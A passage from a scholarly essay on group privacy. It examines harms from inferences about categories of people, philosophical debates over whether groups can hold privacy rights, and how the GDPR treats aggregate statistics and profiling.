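Stigma can also begin with data that nobody collected for research. New York released records of its taxi trips in 2013, with the drivers' licence numbers disguised. A user could infer with some accuracy which drivers were devout Muslims by comparing pauses in their trips with prayer times over a year. A chapter in the volume by Taylor and colleagues warns that somebody might then treat the neighbourhoods where these drivers ended their shifts, or the mosques there, as centres of radicalism. That conclusion would be false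 and unfair, but a suspicious person with a map could easily reach it. The chapter shows that the inference about drivers was possible, but does not report that anybody acted on it.

### When people stay away

People who think they are being watched may change what they do before anyone has inferred anything. A street vendor in New York who hears that the city can map her corner from dashcam pictures may move to a worse spot, even if no dashcam ever caught her and the city has no such map.

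This kind of harm is hard to prove, because people who stay at home leave few traces. Amnesty International (2024) argues that Dutch police cameras at demonstrations have a chilling effect on peaceful assembly. The effect is plausible, but a researcher would need to know how many people would have come without the cameras to measure it.

In a more recent example from Britain, police barred people from a carnival in advance, on grounds that included being perceived as associated with a street gang, Dazed reports. The bans are covered in a 2025 Amnesty report criticising "predictive policing", the use of data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. More than three-quarters of British police forces use such systems, according to The Justice Gap's *Predictive policing condemned by rights group for encouraging 'racist and discriminatory' policing*. A campaigner quoted by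 Dazed calls the carnival bans punishment without a crime. These are critics' accounts, and the police were acting against people they could name. But anyone barred merely because others took them for a gang associate was excluded because of a category, and lost a place at an event that matters to a whole community.

A fairly small change in individual behaviour can seriously damage a group's communal life. Jewish communal prayer, for example, traditionally requires ten adults. If a small congregation has twelve regulars, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of missing a given service, the chance that at least ten come is about 89 per cent. If worry about surveillance raises each person's chance of missing a service to 30 per cent, the chance of reaching ten falls to about 25 per cent. Each member still attends a little over three-quarters as often as before, but the congregation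 loses most of its services.

### The harm of being left out

Being missing from every map may harm a group in a disaster. The volume by Taylor and colleagues describes how researchers tracked the positions of 1.9 million SIM cards after the Haitian earthquake. Nearly 200,000 of the cards that were in the capital during the earthquake had left it 19 days later. Since just under a third of the city's inhabitants were phone subscribers, the researchers estimated that about 630,000 people had left.

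The estimate included people without phones only by assuming that they had moved as phone owners did. If the poorest people stayed behind or fled to different places, the estimate was wrong about them, and aid sent to where the phones went could have missed them. Li and Knoblauch raise the same concern about maps of rescue requests taken from social media, which favour younger and wealthier people and leave out many elderly or poor people.

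Disease control depends on group data too. Researchers used a year of phone records in Kenya to estimate which travel routes spread malaria, and Namibia's malaria programme did similar work with the movements of more than a million people. But in a study of the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 and 2015, Sean Martin McDonald argues that the use of phone records there broke legal standards in pursuit of a poorly defined goal. If an agency cannot say how it would use a map of sick people's movements, it has little reason to take the risk of making one.

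Data on groups are also necessary to detect discrimination. Suppose a tenth of a bank's applicants belong to a minority, and the bank refuses 30 per cent of them and 15 per cent of everyone else. Without a record of which applicants belong to the minority, an inspector sees only an overall refusal rate of 16.5 per cent, which looks unremarkable. The Roermond police kept poor records of their stops, which made it harder to judge whether the stops were fair, and Amnesty recommended keeping better ones.

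Seltzer and Anderson observe that in the United States and Britain, advocates for some vulnerable groups have been among the strongest supporters of detailed census categories. The figures help to justify programmes to remedy past discrimination, and being counted gives a group official recognition. After the Second World War, the Netherlands removed religion from its census and population register. This prevents anyone from using the register to find members of a religious minority, but it also makes it harder to show that the minority is worse off.

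### Does the harm lie only in the use?

One might argue that the inference itself is harmless, since the same data can help or hurt a group. On this view, the harm in 1942 came from the order to remove Japanese Americans, not from the table showing how many lived on each block. The law would then punish bad decisions but not restrict what analysts may infer.

Hermann Habermann, a statistician who has defended the Census Bureau's position, argues that governments always use statistics to make decisions that benefit some people and harm others, and that it is up to those who govern to weigh the common good. Anderson and Seltzer agree about ordinary decisions, such as dividing a budget between regions. But they reply that a table that shows the army where an ethnic group lives is different, because it turns a statistical system into a system of surveillance.

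A more general reply is that a standing map or profile lowers the cost of every later misuse. Suppose that somebody would gain *b* by acting against a group. Finding the group costs *k*, and acting against it costs *m*. Without a map, it pays to act only if

*b* > *k* + *m*.

Once a profile of a category is available for free, using it is profitable whenever the gain, *b*, exceeds the cost of acting on it, *m*. For example, a company might gain 30,000 euros by charging people in a certain category more. If it had to spend 50,000 euros to identify the category and 10,000 to change its prices, it would lose 30,000 euros overall, so it would leave its prices alone. If somebody else had already published the profile, the company would spend only the 10,000 and make 20,000 euros.

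The map affects whether people act only if their gain lies between *m* and *k* + *m*. A government set on removing a minority will probably find it anyway, so the tables of 1942 may have had little effect on whether the removal took place, though they could still make it faster and more thorough. Anderson and Seltzer quote a memo of 14 November 1941, three weeks before Pearl Harbor, in which the presidential adviser John Franklin Carter urged that someone break down the census figures on people of Japanese descent by county, because each district was compiling its own figures with "a terrible lot of work". The Census Bureau had already done that work for other reasons.

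Before the German occupation, Dutch officials built a population register that followed each person "from cradle to grave", to simplify administration and help social research. By early 1941 the head of the registration office had adapted it to create special registers of Jews and Gypsies. About 73 per cent of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40 per cent in Belgium and 25 per cent in France. The countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison does not show how much the register contributed. Seltzer and Anderson also report that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and think the best explanation is that many refugees had avoided registration. This is better evidence of the register's effect, although people who had already fled once may also have been quicker to hide. Because the register contained names, it shows the danger of keeping data on individuals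 more directly than the danger of group inferences.

The risk also accumulates. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that somebody willing to misuse a map gains access to it, the chance of this happening within 30 years is 1 − 0.98<sup>30</sup>, or about 45 per cent. People who consider only the present owner's intentions will underestimate the risk.

Many maps go out of date long before that. A map of tents or food carts may be useless within months. The census figures, however, were less than two years old when the army received them, and most families still lived at the same address. The reply is therefore strongest for lasting features such as ancestry, faith or a settled home, and much weaker for temporary locations.

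The objection also fits some harms better than others. It works well for refusals and police stops, where somebody clearly makes a decision. It works less well for stigma, which can spread without anyone deciding anything, and for people who stay away because they fear a map that may not exist. A defender could say that publishing a finding, or letting people know that they are under observation, is already a use. That is reasonable, but it gives up most of the freedom that the objection was meant to secure for analysts. (Whether an inference that nobody ever publishes or acts on can wrong a group is a separate question.)

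A standing map also makes rescue easier, for the same reason, but the balance between benefit and harm can change with time. A map of who is stranded helps rescuers most in the first days of a flood. Once the water has gone down and people are back home, an agency that keeps the map may mainly be helping those who want to find these people for some other reason.

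## Whether a group can hold a right to privacy, and accounts that need no such right

If each street vendor has a right that the city not map her trade, the city owes this to each vendor separately, and a vendor who does not mind the map can waive her own right. If the vendors hold the right as a group, no single vendor can waive it. A group right might also cover cases in which each person loses too little to have much of a complaint, such as a surcharge of 2 euros, and cases in which nobody has yet acted on an inference.

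### Books, piles and nations

Floridi's chapter in the volume by Taylor and colleagues defends a group right to privacy. He uses a pile of books to compare views of group rights. Sceptics think that rights are like authors, which each book has but the pile does not, so only the members of a group have rights. Moderates think that rights are like flammability, which the pile has because the books do. Floridi holds that some rights belong to the group alone, such as a nation's right to self-determination. He compares these to the weight of the pile, which is too heavy for one person to lift even though no single book is heavy.

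Another part of Floridi's argument concerns data analysis, which targets types of people. He argues that targeting a group also determines who could object. A retailer who wants to reach all the pregnant women in Oxford thereby picks out both a group and the people who could object, even if the women don't know about it. We therefore don't have to establish which groups exist, and which of them have rights, before asking whether somebody has infringed those rights. That would be hopeless, given how many groups any population can form. Floridi compares the women to a slice of cake, and suggests that people often object more to being cut from the cake at all than to what happens to the slice.

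To explain why privacy could be one of the group's own rights, he argues that information about a group partly makes the group what it is. The information is the group's in the way that its memories and customs are, not in the way that its land is, so taking it is more like kidnapping than trespassing. This would explain how a group can have privacy in a public street, where nobody can trespass but kidnapping is still a crime.

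The comparison with books shows that a group may have properties its members lack, but not that a right is ever one of them. Being a target does not confer a right either. A burglar may choose a street because its residents are rich, but that does not give the street a right against burglary. The argument for a group right therefore depends mostly on the claim about identity. That claim suits a congregation with memories and customs, but it is much harder to apply to vendors without permits, who on Floridi's view became a group because an analyst looked for them. The analyst can hardly violate a group's identity by the same act that creates the group. If the wrong lies in creating the group, it is a wrong to the individuals who were there before.

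Floridi says people should begin to consider at least the moderate version, in which a group has privacy because its members do, so his case does not depend entirely on the strong version. Even the moderate version would require lawmakers to consider more than whether data identify anyone.

### A private funeral

Floridi tests the difference on two cases. In the first, a Californian law in force since 2015 lets minors delete what they have posted online. The law refers to minors as a group only as shorthand, since the right belongs to each minor. In the second case, close friends and relatives hold a private funeral. Floridi finds it very counterintuitive to say that each mourner has a right to a private funeral, or that the privacy they want is the sum of their individual privacies. He thinks the right belongs to the mourners as a group.

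A cousin might want to film the funeral and put the video online. If the privacy of the funeral were only the sum of each mourner's privacy, she could give up her own share, and the others could ask only to be edited out. But they could reasonably object to any video, even one that showed only the cousin and the coffin, which supports Floridi. Bloustein could reply that each mourner has a claim against the cousin because they came together in confidence. The video would be forbidden under either description, so the example does not show which is right.

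The funeral is also a case of confidentiality within a group. The mourners know one another, want to keep a shared experience from outsiders, and have decided whom to invite, whereas the vendors have decided nothing together. The funeral would become a case of inference if nobody filmed it but an analyst found that forty phones had spent an hour at a cemetery and then gone to the same house. The analyst would have broken no confidence, but the mourners could still object together because they were already a group. The example may therefore support a group's right against some inferences, as long as its members know they are a group, but it does not support one for a category of people who have never met.

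### What smokers could have forbidden

Loi and Christen accept Floridi's argument for self-aware groups that want to keep confidences. The football club Juventus, for example, has an interest in hiding from its opponents that a player cannot train, which is distinct from the player's own interest in keeping a personal problem private. But they doubt that the argument extends to inferences about categories. They ask whether anybody has a right to inferential privacy before asking who would hold it.

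An absolute right of this kind would oblige everyone else never to draw valid inferences about a person's sensitive features. Smokers could then have forbidden the research that linked smoking to cancer, since it allowed insurers to infer a higher risk for every smoker. Loi and Christen consider it unreasonable to give smokers this power, either individually or as a group. The finding also matters to people who might take up smoking, including people not yet born. Their interests may differ from those of current smokers, who may be unable to quit and may care most about avoiding higher premiums.

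Some inferences are also involuntary. Someone may realise from small signs that a friend has lost her job. A duty not to realise this would be unreasonable, because people cannot have a duty to do something they are unable to do.

Loi and Christen also cite the view, which they trace to the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, that people lose their right to privacy over what they make public. If you leave a picture where everyone can see it, you can hardly claim that others must not look. Other philosophers reply that people can give up such a right only by an intentional act. The vendors' case is difficult for both views. A vendor intends customers to see her cart, because she could not sell anything otherwise. But she could not have shown anyone the timetable of unlicensed trade across the city, because she does not know it herself.

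The example of the smokers rules out an absolute right, but most rights have limits. A right to free speech, for example, does not include a right to shout through somebody's window all night. Loi and Christen allow for a limited right to as much inferential privacy as is possible without unreasonable burdens on others. This right would not have prevented the cancer research, because many people would have died without it. It might prevent an insurer from refusing applicants by postcode if a few questions about their health would serve nearly as well. Loi and Christen admit that the boundaries of such a right will often be unclear. A city, for instance, could argue that finding unlicensed vendors by other means costs too much.

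### Who could hold the limited right

If a limited right to privacy exists, whether a category of people could hold it depends partly on what rights are for. According to the *interest theory*, a right protects an interest of its holder that is important enough to put others under a duty. According to the *will theory*, a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty, so the holder can insist on it or waive it.

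Loi and Christen argue that a category cannot hold the right under either theory. On the interest theory, it fails because it has no interests beyond those of its members. Loi and Christen test this with a society that criminalises homosexuality so thoroughly that gay people cannot form a community. These people have a very strong interest in not being sorted by sexual orientation, but Loi and Christen hold that it is only the sum of many similar individual interests, since there is no shared life or plan for it to serve. On the will theory, a category cannot insist on a right or waive it, because it has no representative and its members cannot decide together unless they organise, in which case they are no longer a mere category.

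The will theory seems to exclude too many potential holders of rights. A baby cannot insist on duties or waive them either, which many philosophers regard as a reason to reject the theory. Its defenders can reply that a guardian decides for the baby, but a category could have a guardian too. A baby's guardian, however, looks after someone with interests of her own, so we still have to ask whether a category has interests.

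Under the interest theory, a right-holder need not be aware of anything, since people keep their interests while asleep. The question is therefore whether a map could harm the vendors as a group without harming any individual vendor. This is hard to imagine, because fines, lost sales and fear all happen to individuals. A partial exception is the loss of a whole market that attracts customers because many carts stand together, but the people who keep such a market going have usually begun to act as a group.

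Loi and Christen leave open whether self-aware groups have a right against inferences. A congregation that meets every week could claim one under both theories, because it has an interest in its survival that can outlast any member, and people who can speak for it. They also treat self-awareness as a matter of degree. In its early days, Facebook showed people who liked a little-known band a list of everyone else who liked it, and the people on some of these lists could have formed communities.

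### Interests that nobody holds alone

Alessandro Mantelero, an Italian law professor who also wrote for the volume by Taylor and colleagues, disagrees that only individual interests are at stake. His example is a credit score that a company calculates for a small area and applies to everyone who lives there. Some residents may not mind how the company uses their data, but Mantelero thinks the people of the area have a general interest in not being stigmatised as bad debtors. He calls this interest *non-aggregative*, because people disagree about it and adding up their preferences would not reveal it. It rests on values that a society treats as fundamental, such as equality, much as environmental protection does. The resulting right of "collective privacy" limits harm to the group from invasive or discriminatory uses of data and has little to do with secrecy.

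Mantelero borrows his terms from the legal theorist Dwight Newman, and quotes Newman's definition of a collectivity, whose members must identify themselves in some non-trivial way as belonging to it. The residents of a scoring area do not meet this condition, since most of them do not know where its borders are. If the interest Mantelero defends rests on the values of a whole society, it seems to belong to that society and not to the residents, so "a right of the group" is a misleading name for it. The interest is no less important for that, and a law can protect it without settling who holds it, just as a law can protect a river.

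Bart van der Sloot, one of the volume's editors, looks for an answer in human rights law. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. Its drafters mainly wanted to stop states from abusing their power, and expected groups to be among the complainants. The European Court of Human Rights later tied the article closely to the individual's personality, but it has still protected group interests indirectly, through individual members. In 2001, for example, it treated living in a caravan as part of a British woman's ethnic identity as a Gypsy. In 2012, in a case brought by a Roma man in Turkey, it accepted that severe enough stereotyping of a group can affect its members' private life. It found no violation in either case. Since 2002 it has also let some companies rely on the article to protect their business premises.

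If a company can have something like a home, that supports a right to privacy for organised groups such as congregations more than for a category of people such as vendors, because a company has a board that can speak for it. Van der Sloot recognises that a profiled group has no clear membership or single will, and that its profile may change every day. He does not find these objections decisive, because he thinks they are practical problems that arise largely from a legal system built for individuals.

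His better argument is that privacy can also be a duty of the state not to use its power arbitrarily. No one has to prove a personal loss for this duty to apply, so it covers a city that watches a whole trade without good reason. It applies less well to an insurer, which is not a state. The duty also makes a group right largely unnecessary, because the state would have the duty regardless of who could claim it.

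Van der Sloot tries several analogies for a right against being profiled, and suggests that the best may be "wrongful life", a legal claim in which a child argues that it should never have been born. A profiled group would likewise be complaining about its own existence. He has doubts about this analogy, and it has the same problem as Floridi's slice of cake. The people in a group can have a reason not to want to be one, but it is odd to attribute that reason to the group itself.

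### Rights that members hold jointly

*Limiting Access to Certain Anonymous Information* (Asgarinia, 2024) distinguishes a *corporate* right, which a group holds as a single entity, from a less demanding *collective* right, which its members hold jointly. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a collective right can exist when people have an interest, as members of a group, in a public good, and their interests together justify a duty that no single member's interest would justify.

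This seems to be just what small losses require. Suppose, with invented figures, that a map costs each of 5,000 vendors 200 dollars a year in lost sales, and that doing without it would cost the city 300,000 dollars a year. No vendor's loss comes close to outweighing the city's cost, but together they lose a million dollars. If *n* people each lose *b*, and preventing their loss costs *c*, the cases in question are those where

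*b* < *c* < *nb*.

Asgarinia argues that categories formed by algorithms do not have collective rights either. For Raz, a collective right concerns a good from which no member of the group can logically be excluded, such as living in a cultured society. Clean air is not such a good, because only a lack of technology prevents someone from selling it person by person, and Raz treats access to it as an individual right. Asgarinia holds that some members of a category can also be excluded from its privacy. For example, a city might delete its map of Queens but keep its map of Brooklyn. She rejects a corporate right on similar grounds. Some goods, such as a shared culture, are valuable only because many people take part in them, but the members of a category do not take part in its privacy together.

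She adds that people must know they belong to a group before they can have interests as members of it. This is less convincing, because a toddler born into a linguistic minority surely has an interest in the survival of its language, even though she does not know she belongs to it. But if the city has a duty to weigh the effects of its policies, it must count all 5,000 vendors' losses whether or not anybody holds a right, collective or individual, against them.

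Asgarinia's earlier chapter, *Big Data as Tracking Technology and Problems of the Group* (2023), was more favourable to a group right. She gave two reasons why such a right could not be reduced to the rights of individuals. First, a model built from the records of patients who agreed can still affect patients who supplied no data. Second, members want different things, so the group's interest cannot be the sum of theirs.

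Neither reason establishes a group right. The patients who supplied no data have a complaint, but each could have it individually. If members want different things, that is at least as good a reason to doubt that the group has a single interest. Asgarinia accepted in 2023 that neither standard theory of group rights fitted these groups. She proposed to justify the right by its practical value, for example where revealing health information about a group would damage its members' relations with other people. That is a good reason to protect the members, but protecting people does not always require a new right.

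By 2024 she had drawn much the same conclusion. In an example from the later article, researchers cluster more than 60,000 shopping records and find that 88 per cent of people with certain shopping habits are thought to be gay. An intolerant government then uses the pattern to deny education and jobs to people with those habits. Asgarinia argues that a group can lose privacy here without having a right to it. The government and others instead have a duty to protect the vulnerable, which forbids them to access information about a group when this is likely to expose it to harm. She suggests that researchers could encrypt such patterns.

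This duty applies even if no member of the group knows about the pattern. But it requires someone to judge who is vulnerable, and a government that wants to persecute a minority will not judge fairly. Researchers may also not realize that a pattern is dangerous until they have seen it.

### When a category does not know it exists

People cannot organise around a profile they have never heard of. Helm identifies this as one of the main new challenges to group privacy, since algorithms create groups whose members are unaware of them. The vendors could find out about a map because inspectors would start turning up at unusual corners, but people who own both a red Opel Corsa and a Jack Russell terrier would probably never learn that an insurer had grouped them.

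If only self-aware groups can hold a right against inferences, an analyst could prevent the right from arising by keeping the profile secret, and would have an incentive to do so. The people who most needed the right would then be the least likely to have it. Loi and Christen can reply that each member might still have an individual right, which secrecy does not remove. This seems correct, but someone still has to discover the profile and act on that right.

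Mantelero thinks this is why profiled people need somebody to represent them, as consumer bodies represent buyers who never meet. Loi and Christen accept that a third party could act for individuals who happen to form a group. Both sides would let an outside body complain, so they disagree less than it seems. The difference would matter most when members want different things. A body that represents many individuals can leave out those who are happy with the profile, but one that represents the group has to take a single position for everybody.

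Kieron O'Hara and Dave Robertson, also writing in the volume by Taylor and colleagues, worry about the amount of work. If each of *x* people belongs to *m* groups that they know of, and the average group has *n* members, there are

*mx* / *n*

groups to protect. In a city of a million people who each belong to 20 groups with an average of 50 members, that makes 400,000. The number of groups that software could form from the same people has more than 300,000 digits. O'Hara and Robertson therefore propose to protect only groups that people understand themselves to belong to. This makes the task manageable, but it leaves out the postcode and the dog owners. A rule about how companies may use profiles would avoid the problem, because nobody would have to list the groups in advance.

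*A Theory of Group Privacy* offers a further defence, which starts from the individual. It argues that people have an interest in their social identity, which comes from taking part in social groups, and that they can lose control over it while remaining anonymous. A worshipper whose mosque appears on a map of suspected radicals might well feel this loss of control, even if nobody knows her name. The argument gives her strong grounds for complaint, but it is less clear how it helps the dog owners, who have no social identity as owners of a particular breed and car.

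### The norms of the street

Other accounts explain what can be wrong with a group inference without requiring a group right. In her theory of contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum judges a flow of information by whether it follows the norms of the setting the information comes from. Describing a flow requires five parameters: the subject of the information, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes from sender to recipient. These terms, called the transmission principle, might require confidentiality or allow a sale.

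| Parameter | A passer-by sees a cart | The city buys a year of photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One vendor | Vendors without permits, as a category |
| Sender | The vendor, by standing there | A dashcam company |
| Recipient | Whoever walks past | The licensing office |
| Type of information | One cart at one moment | When and where the trade takes place |
| Transmission principle | Anyone present may look | A sale that the vendors do not know about |

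All five parameters differ between the two flows, although both begin on the same public pavement. Vendors can therefore complain even though anybody could have seen them, because the norm that lets people look at a cart does not let a company sell the vendors' collective timetable to the people who fine them.

Under Nissenbaum's theory, a new flow of information that breaks established norms is wrong unless it serves the interests of those affected, wider moral and political values, and the purposes of the setting better than the old flow did. An inspector may walk down the street and look, and an aid agency might be allowed to use phone records after an earthquake, although no earlier norm provided for this.

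The theory gives less guidance where norms are missing or contested. Residents, restaurant owners and vendors may disagree about what a city should know of its pavements, even if they have all lived in the city for years. Some established norms are also unjust, and the theory's first step favours them. Inference is also hard for the theory to handle, because it need not involve a new recipient. If the licensing office already held the photographs for a good reason, one of its analysts could work out the vendors' timetable without any information leaving the office. One can treat the timetable as a new type of information that the office should not have, but then somebody has to decide when a conclusion differs enough from the data to need its own norm.

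### What one truck teaches a detector about another

Salomé Viljoen, an American legal scholar, distinguishes two kinds of relations that data create. A *vertical* relation connects a person to the company that collects her data. *Horizontal* relations connect her to people who share some feature with her, because the company can apply what it learns from her to them. Viljoen argues that horizontal relations produce most of the value of data and much of the harm. Laws that give each person control over her own data, or payment for it, deal only with the vertical relation.

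For example, a photograph of a licensed food truck can help train a detector that later finds an unlicensed truck across the city. Asking the licensed truck's owner for consent, or paying him, would not help the owner of the unlicensed truck.

On this account, data collection is wrong if it creates or deepens unjust relations between people, for example by making a poor and already over-policed trade easier to punish. It can be wrong even with the consent of everyone in the data, and individual consent is not always necessary for it to be right. Viljoen wants public institutions to decide which purposes justify collecting data, and wants the people affected by the results to have a say. A mandatory census could pass this test, and so could using water meters to plan for a drought.

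The theory depends on a separate account of which relations are unjust. Someone who thinks unlicensed vendors compete unfairly with those who pay for permits will see the map as correcting an injustice. Democratic decisions do not solve this problem, because a majority may vote for the map, and vendors who are not citizens may have no vote. The theory needs some protection for outvoted minorities, which is hard to provide without giving them, or their members, something like a right.

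### Predictions made from other people's data

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff defines a wrong that closely matches group inferences, the violation of *predictive privacy*. He says someone violates the predictive privacy of a person or group by using data on many other people to predict sensitive information about that person or group, against their will or without their knowledge. The prediction must also lead to decisions that affect somebody's well-being or freedom.

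Under Mühlhoff's definition, an insurer violates an applicant's predictive privacy if it turns her down because of her neighbours' health, whether or not she is healthy. Loi and Christen's inferential privacy, by contrast, covers only valid inferences. Mühlhoff also distinguishes finding a pattern from applying it. Researchers can establish that smoking causes cancer without violating anybody's predictive privacy, as long as they do not use the result to make decisions about people who have not agreed to it. An insurer violates predictive privacy if it uses the result to price policies without its customers' agreement. A patient who asks her doctor to predict her risk has no complaint, because she wanted to know.

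The definition seems too broad because it includes predictions that help people. In Haiti, estimates from phone records guided efforts to prevent cholera, and those decisions affected people's well-being. Asgarinia says Mühlhoff is concerned with unfair and harmful uses that lead to adverse decisions, which would exclude the work in Haiti. But the account then needs a test of fairness as well as a definition of prediction.

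It is also unclear what counts as sensitive information and what counts as a prediction. Health information is plainly sensitive, but the lack of a permit may not be. A photograph of a cart at noon yesterday records a fact, while the claim that a cart will be there at noon tomorrow is a prediction, and inspectors might use both on the same morning.

### One map and three uses

None of these authors discusses the vendor map, but one can apply their accounts to it. The answers differ more clearly across three cases: the city uses the map to send inspectors, a vendors' association buys it to argue for more permits, or it stays on a server and nobody looks at it.

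| Account | The city sends inspectors | An association argues for permits | Nobody uses the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's own right | Wrong | Wrong unless the vendors agreed as a group | Wrong |
| A limited right of each member | Wrong if the city could reasonably do without it | Probably acceptable | Wrong if it was easy to avoid |
| Collective privacy | Wrong if discriminatory | Acceptable | A risk to assess |
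| A limit on state power | Wrong if arbitrary | Does not apply | Wrong if the city had no good reason to collect the data |
| Duty to the vulnerable | Wrong if it exposes vendors to serious harm | Acceptable if the map stays with the association | Wrong only if harm is likely |
| Contextual integrity | Suspect, and hard to justify | Suspect, but easier to justify | Suspect if the photographs changed hands |
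| Relational theory | Wrong if it deepens an injustice | Acceptable if vendors have a say | Depends on who controls the map |
| Predictive privacy | Wrong if a missing permit is sensitive | Possibly wrong if vendors do not know | No violation |

A right held by the group itself is the only account on which all three uses are wrong unless the vendors agree, with no further conditions. This is a disadvantage in the association's case, because most vendors would presumably welcome the campaign but have never been organised as a group that could give permission. A strict group right would block a use of the map that helps them, and no individual vendor could waive it. If the association may waive the right on everyone's behalf, someone has to explain why it can speak for vendors who never joined.

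The disagreement about the unused map is over whether an inference can wrong people without affecting them. A stranger who reads your diary similarly wrongs you, even if he tells nobody and forgets it. But you had kept the diary closed, whereas the vendors sold food in the street, and the analyst may not have learned anything about any particular vendor. The diary is a closer comparison for a congregation that meets in secret. The vendors' best reason to object to an unused map is that somebody may use it later, and that reason does not require a group right.

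A theory of privacy cannot by itself settle whether the city's own use of the map is wrong, because the answer also depends on whether the permit rule is fair. The vendors on the map are breaking a rule, and fining someone for breaking a fair rule is not usually wrong, even if the fine hurts. If permits are available to anyone who sells safe food, the city has a reasonable case for finding vendors who do not bother to get one. If the city issues so few permits that most vendors could never get one, the map mainly helps it punish people for a shortage it created. Nearly all the accounts in the table would imply different verdicts on these two cases, even if the photographs, detector and map were identical.

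## How the GDPR separates personal data from facts about groups

The GDPR gives rights to individuals and none to groups, so the dispute over whether groups have a right of their own has little bearing on how the law works today. Its duties depend on whether a piece of information counts as personal data. If it does, whoever decides how to use it (the *controller*) needs a legal ground, must tell people how it is being used and must answer their requests. If it does not, the GDPR imposes no duties, however much the information affects people. A group inference usually starts from personal data, becomes a fact about a category, which is not personal data, and becomes personal data again when somebody uses it to judge an individual.

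### Four conditions for personal data

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". In 2007, Europe's data protection authorities published a joint opinion that split the nearly identical definition in the GDPR's predecessor into four conditions, all of which have to hold.

The phrase *any information* excludes very little. It includes opinions, predictions and mistakes, so a false conclusion that an applicant is ill is personal data about her, just as a true one would be. In this respect the GDPR is broader than Loi and Christen's inferential privacy, which covers only valid inferences.

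The phrase *relating to* is harder to interpret. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an Irish trainee accountant who wanted to see his examination script, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. A medical file relates to the patient by its content. The 2007 opinion illustrates purpose with the value of a house. Data protection law does not apply if someone uses the figure only to show the level of prices in a district, but the figure relates to the owner once a tax office uses it to work out what the owner owes. For effect, the opinion describes a taxi company that tracks its cars by satellite so that it can send the nearest one. The company can also use the data to check whether drivers speed or take odd routes, so the data relate to the drivers too.

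Any one of these links is enough. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, notes that the Court inferred this from the word "or" in its own formula.

A person can be *identifiable* without being named. According to recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the GDPR's articles, a person is identifiable if somebody could pick them out by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, the time and the available technology. The same recital excludes anonymous information from the regulation, including when it is used for statistics or research. In 2014 the authorities listed three risks that good anonymisation should remove. One was inference, which means deducing a person's attribute with significant probability. Taken literally, this would mean that no dataset that supports good predictions is anonymous, which is close to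 the position that Dwork and her colleagues rejected in the census dispute.

*Natural person* means a living human being, so the definition excludes companies, the dead, congregations, streets and age groups. Information about a small group can still relate to each member, for example "the family at number 12 is behind with the rent".

### From medical bills to a refused application

Vedder's example of an insurer shows how these conditions apply to a group inference. Suppose the insurer holds the records of 10,000 people in one postcode and calculates that 1,200 of them, or 12 per cent, have made a large claim. It then refuses new applicants from that postcode.

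The GDPR applies in full while the insurer collects and analyses the records. The insurer needs a legal ground under Article 6 and, because the records concern health, an exception under Article 9, such as explicit consent. It has to tell people why it uses their data. They can ask for a copy, have errors corrected and sometimes have the record erased or object to its use. Calculating an average from the records uses personal data, even if the average itself is not personal data.

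These rights belong only to the people in the records, so a resident who has never been insured there has no say in the calculation. Exercising the rights also has little effect on the result. If one person who made a claim has her record erased before the calculation, the rate falls from 12.00 to 11.99 per cent.

Article 5 makes it easier to reuse data for statistics. Under recital 162, the result of statistical work is "not personal data, but aggregate data", and nobody is to use it to support decisions about a particular person. An insurer that plans to refuse applicants by postcode therefore should not rely on the exception. The rule is sensible because it ties the easier treatment of statistics to how people will use them. However, a recital only guides the interpretation of the articles, and an authority would have to know the insurer's plans to enforce it. The rule is also weak against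 a company that buys the finished statistics and has never held any of the underlying records.

The table has one line for each postcode, and most lawyers would call it anonymous. The insurer may then keep it indefinitely, sell it or publish it without telling anybody. Residents have no right to see the figure for their own postcode or to have a wrong one corrected. The main EU rules for such information are meant to help it circulate. A 2018 regulation on the free flow of non-personal data gives "aggregate and anonymised datasets" as an example of what it covers, and restricts governments from requiring companies to store such data in their own country. (A reform now under negotiation would merge that regulation into a broader Data Act, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.)

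Information about a group can sometimes be personal data. If a postcode contains a single household, the postcode's claims rate is information about that household. If a count shows that all 40 residents of a care home have an infection, it reveals the health of each resident, because anyone can find out who lives there. A computer model trained on personal records can also contain some of those records. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, said in December 2024 that such a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it is insignificant.

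Recital 162 also does not fully support the argument that the table is anonymous. Under the recital, statistical results are not personal data, but this assumes that nobody will use them to make decisions about individuals, which the insurer intends to do. One could argue that the 12 per cent figure relates to each resident because of the purpose it is used for, and that the insurer can easily find out who the residents are. The usual reply is that nobody is identifiable in the table itself, and the recital does not settle the question.

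Once a resident applies and the insurer labels her "high risk", it holds personal data about her again. She can ask for a copy, which under the Board's guidance includes conclusions the insurer has drawn about her. But she may have nothing to correct, because a file recording that she lives in a postcode where 12 per cent of people make large claims can be accurate even if she is in excellent health. Article 16 would let her add a statement to an incomplete file, but the insurer could still refuse her.

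| | Records of insured people | Claims rate of the postcode | "High risk" label on an applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data? | Yes | Usually not | Yes |
| Who has rights over it | The people in the records | Nobody | The applicant |
| Main duties | Legal ground, notice, limits on reuse, stricter rules for health | None, unless somebody is identifiable | Legal ground, notice, accuracy, limits on automated decisions |
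| What a person can do | See, correct or sometimes erase her record | Nothing under the GDPR | Challenge the label, but hardly the average behind it |

The insurer may also never apply the rate to a named person. It could put unaddressed leaflets with a generous offer through every door in the healthy streets and none in the others. People in the other streets would miss the offer because of a group profile, but the insurer would not have processed any data about them in choosing where to send the leaflets.

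### Decisions without a human being

Article 22 is the GDPR's most specific rule on applying profiles. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone insurance could well qualify. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to review it.

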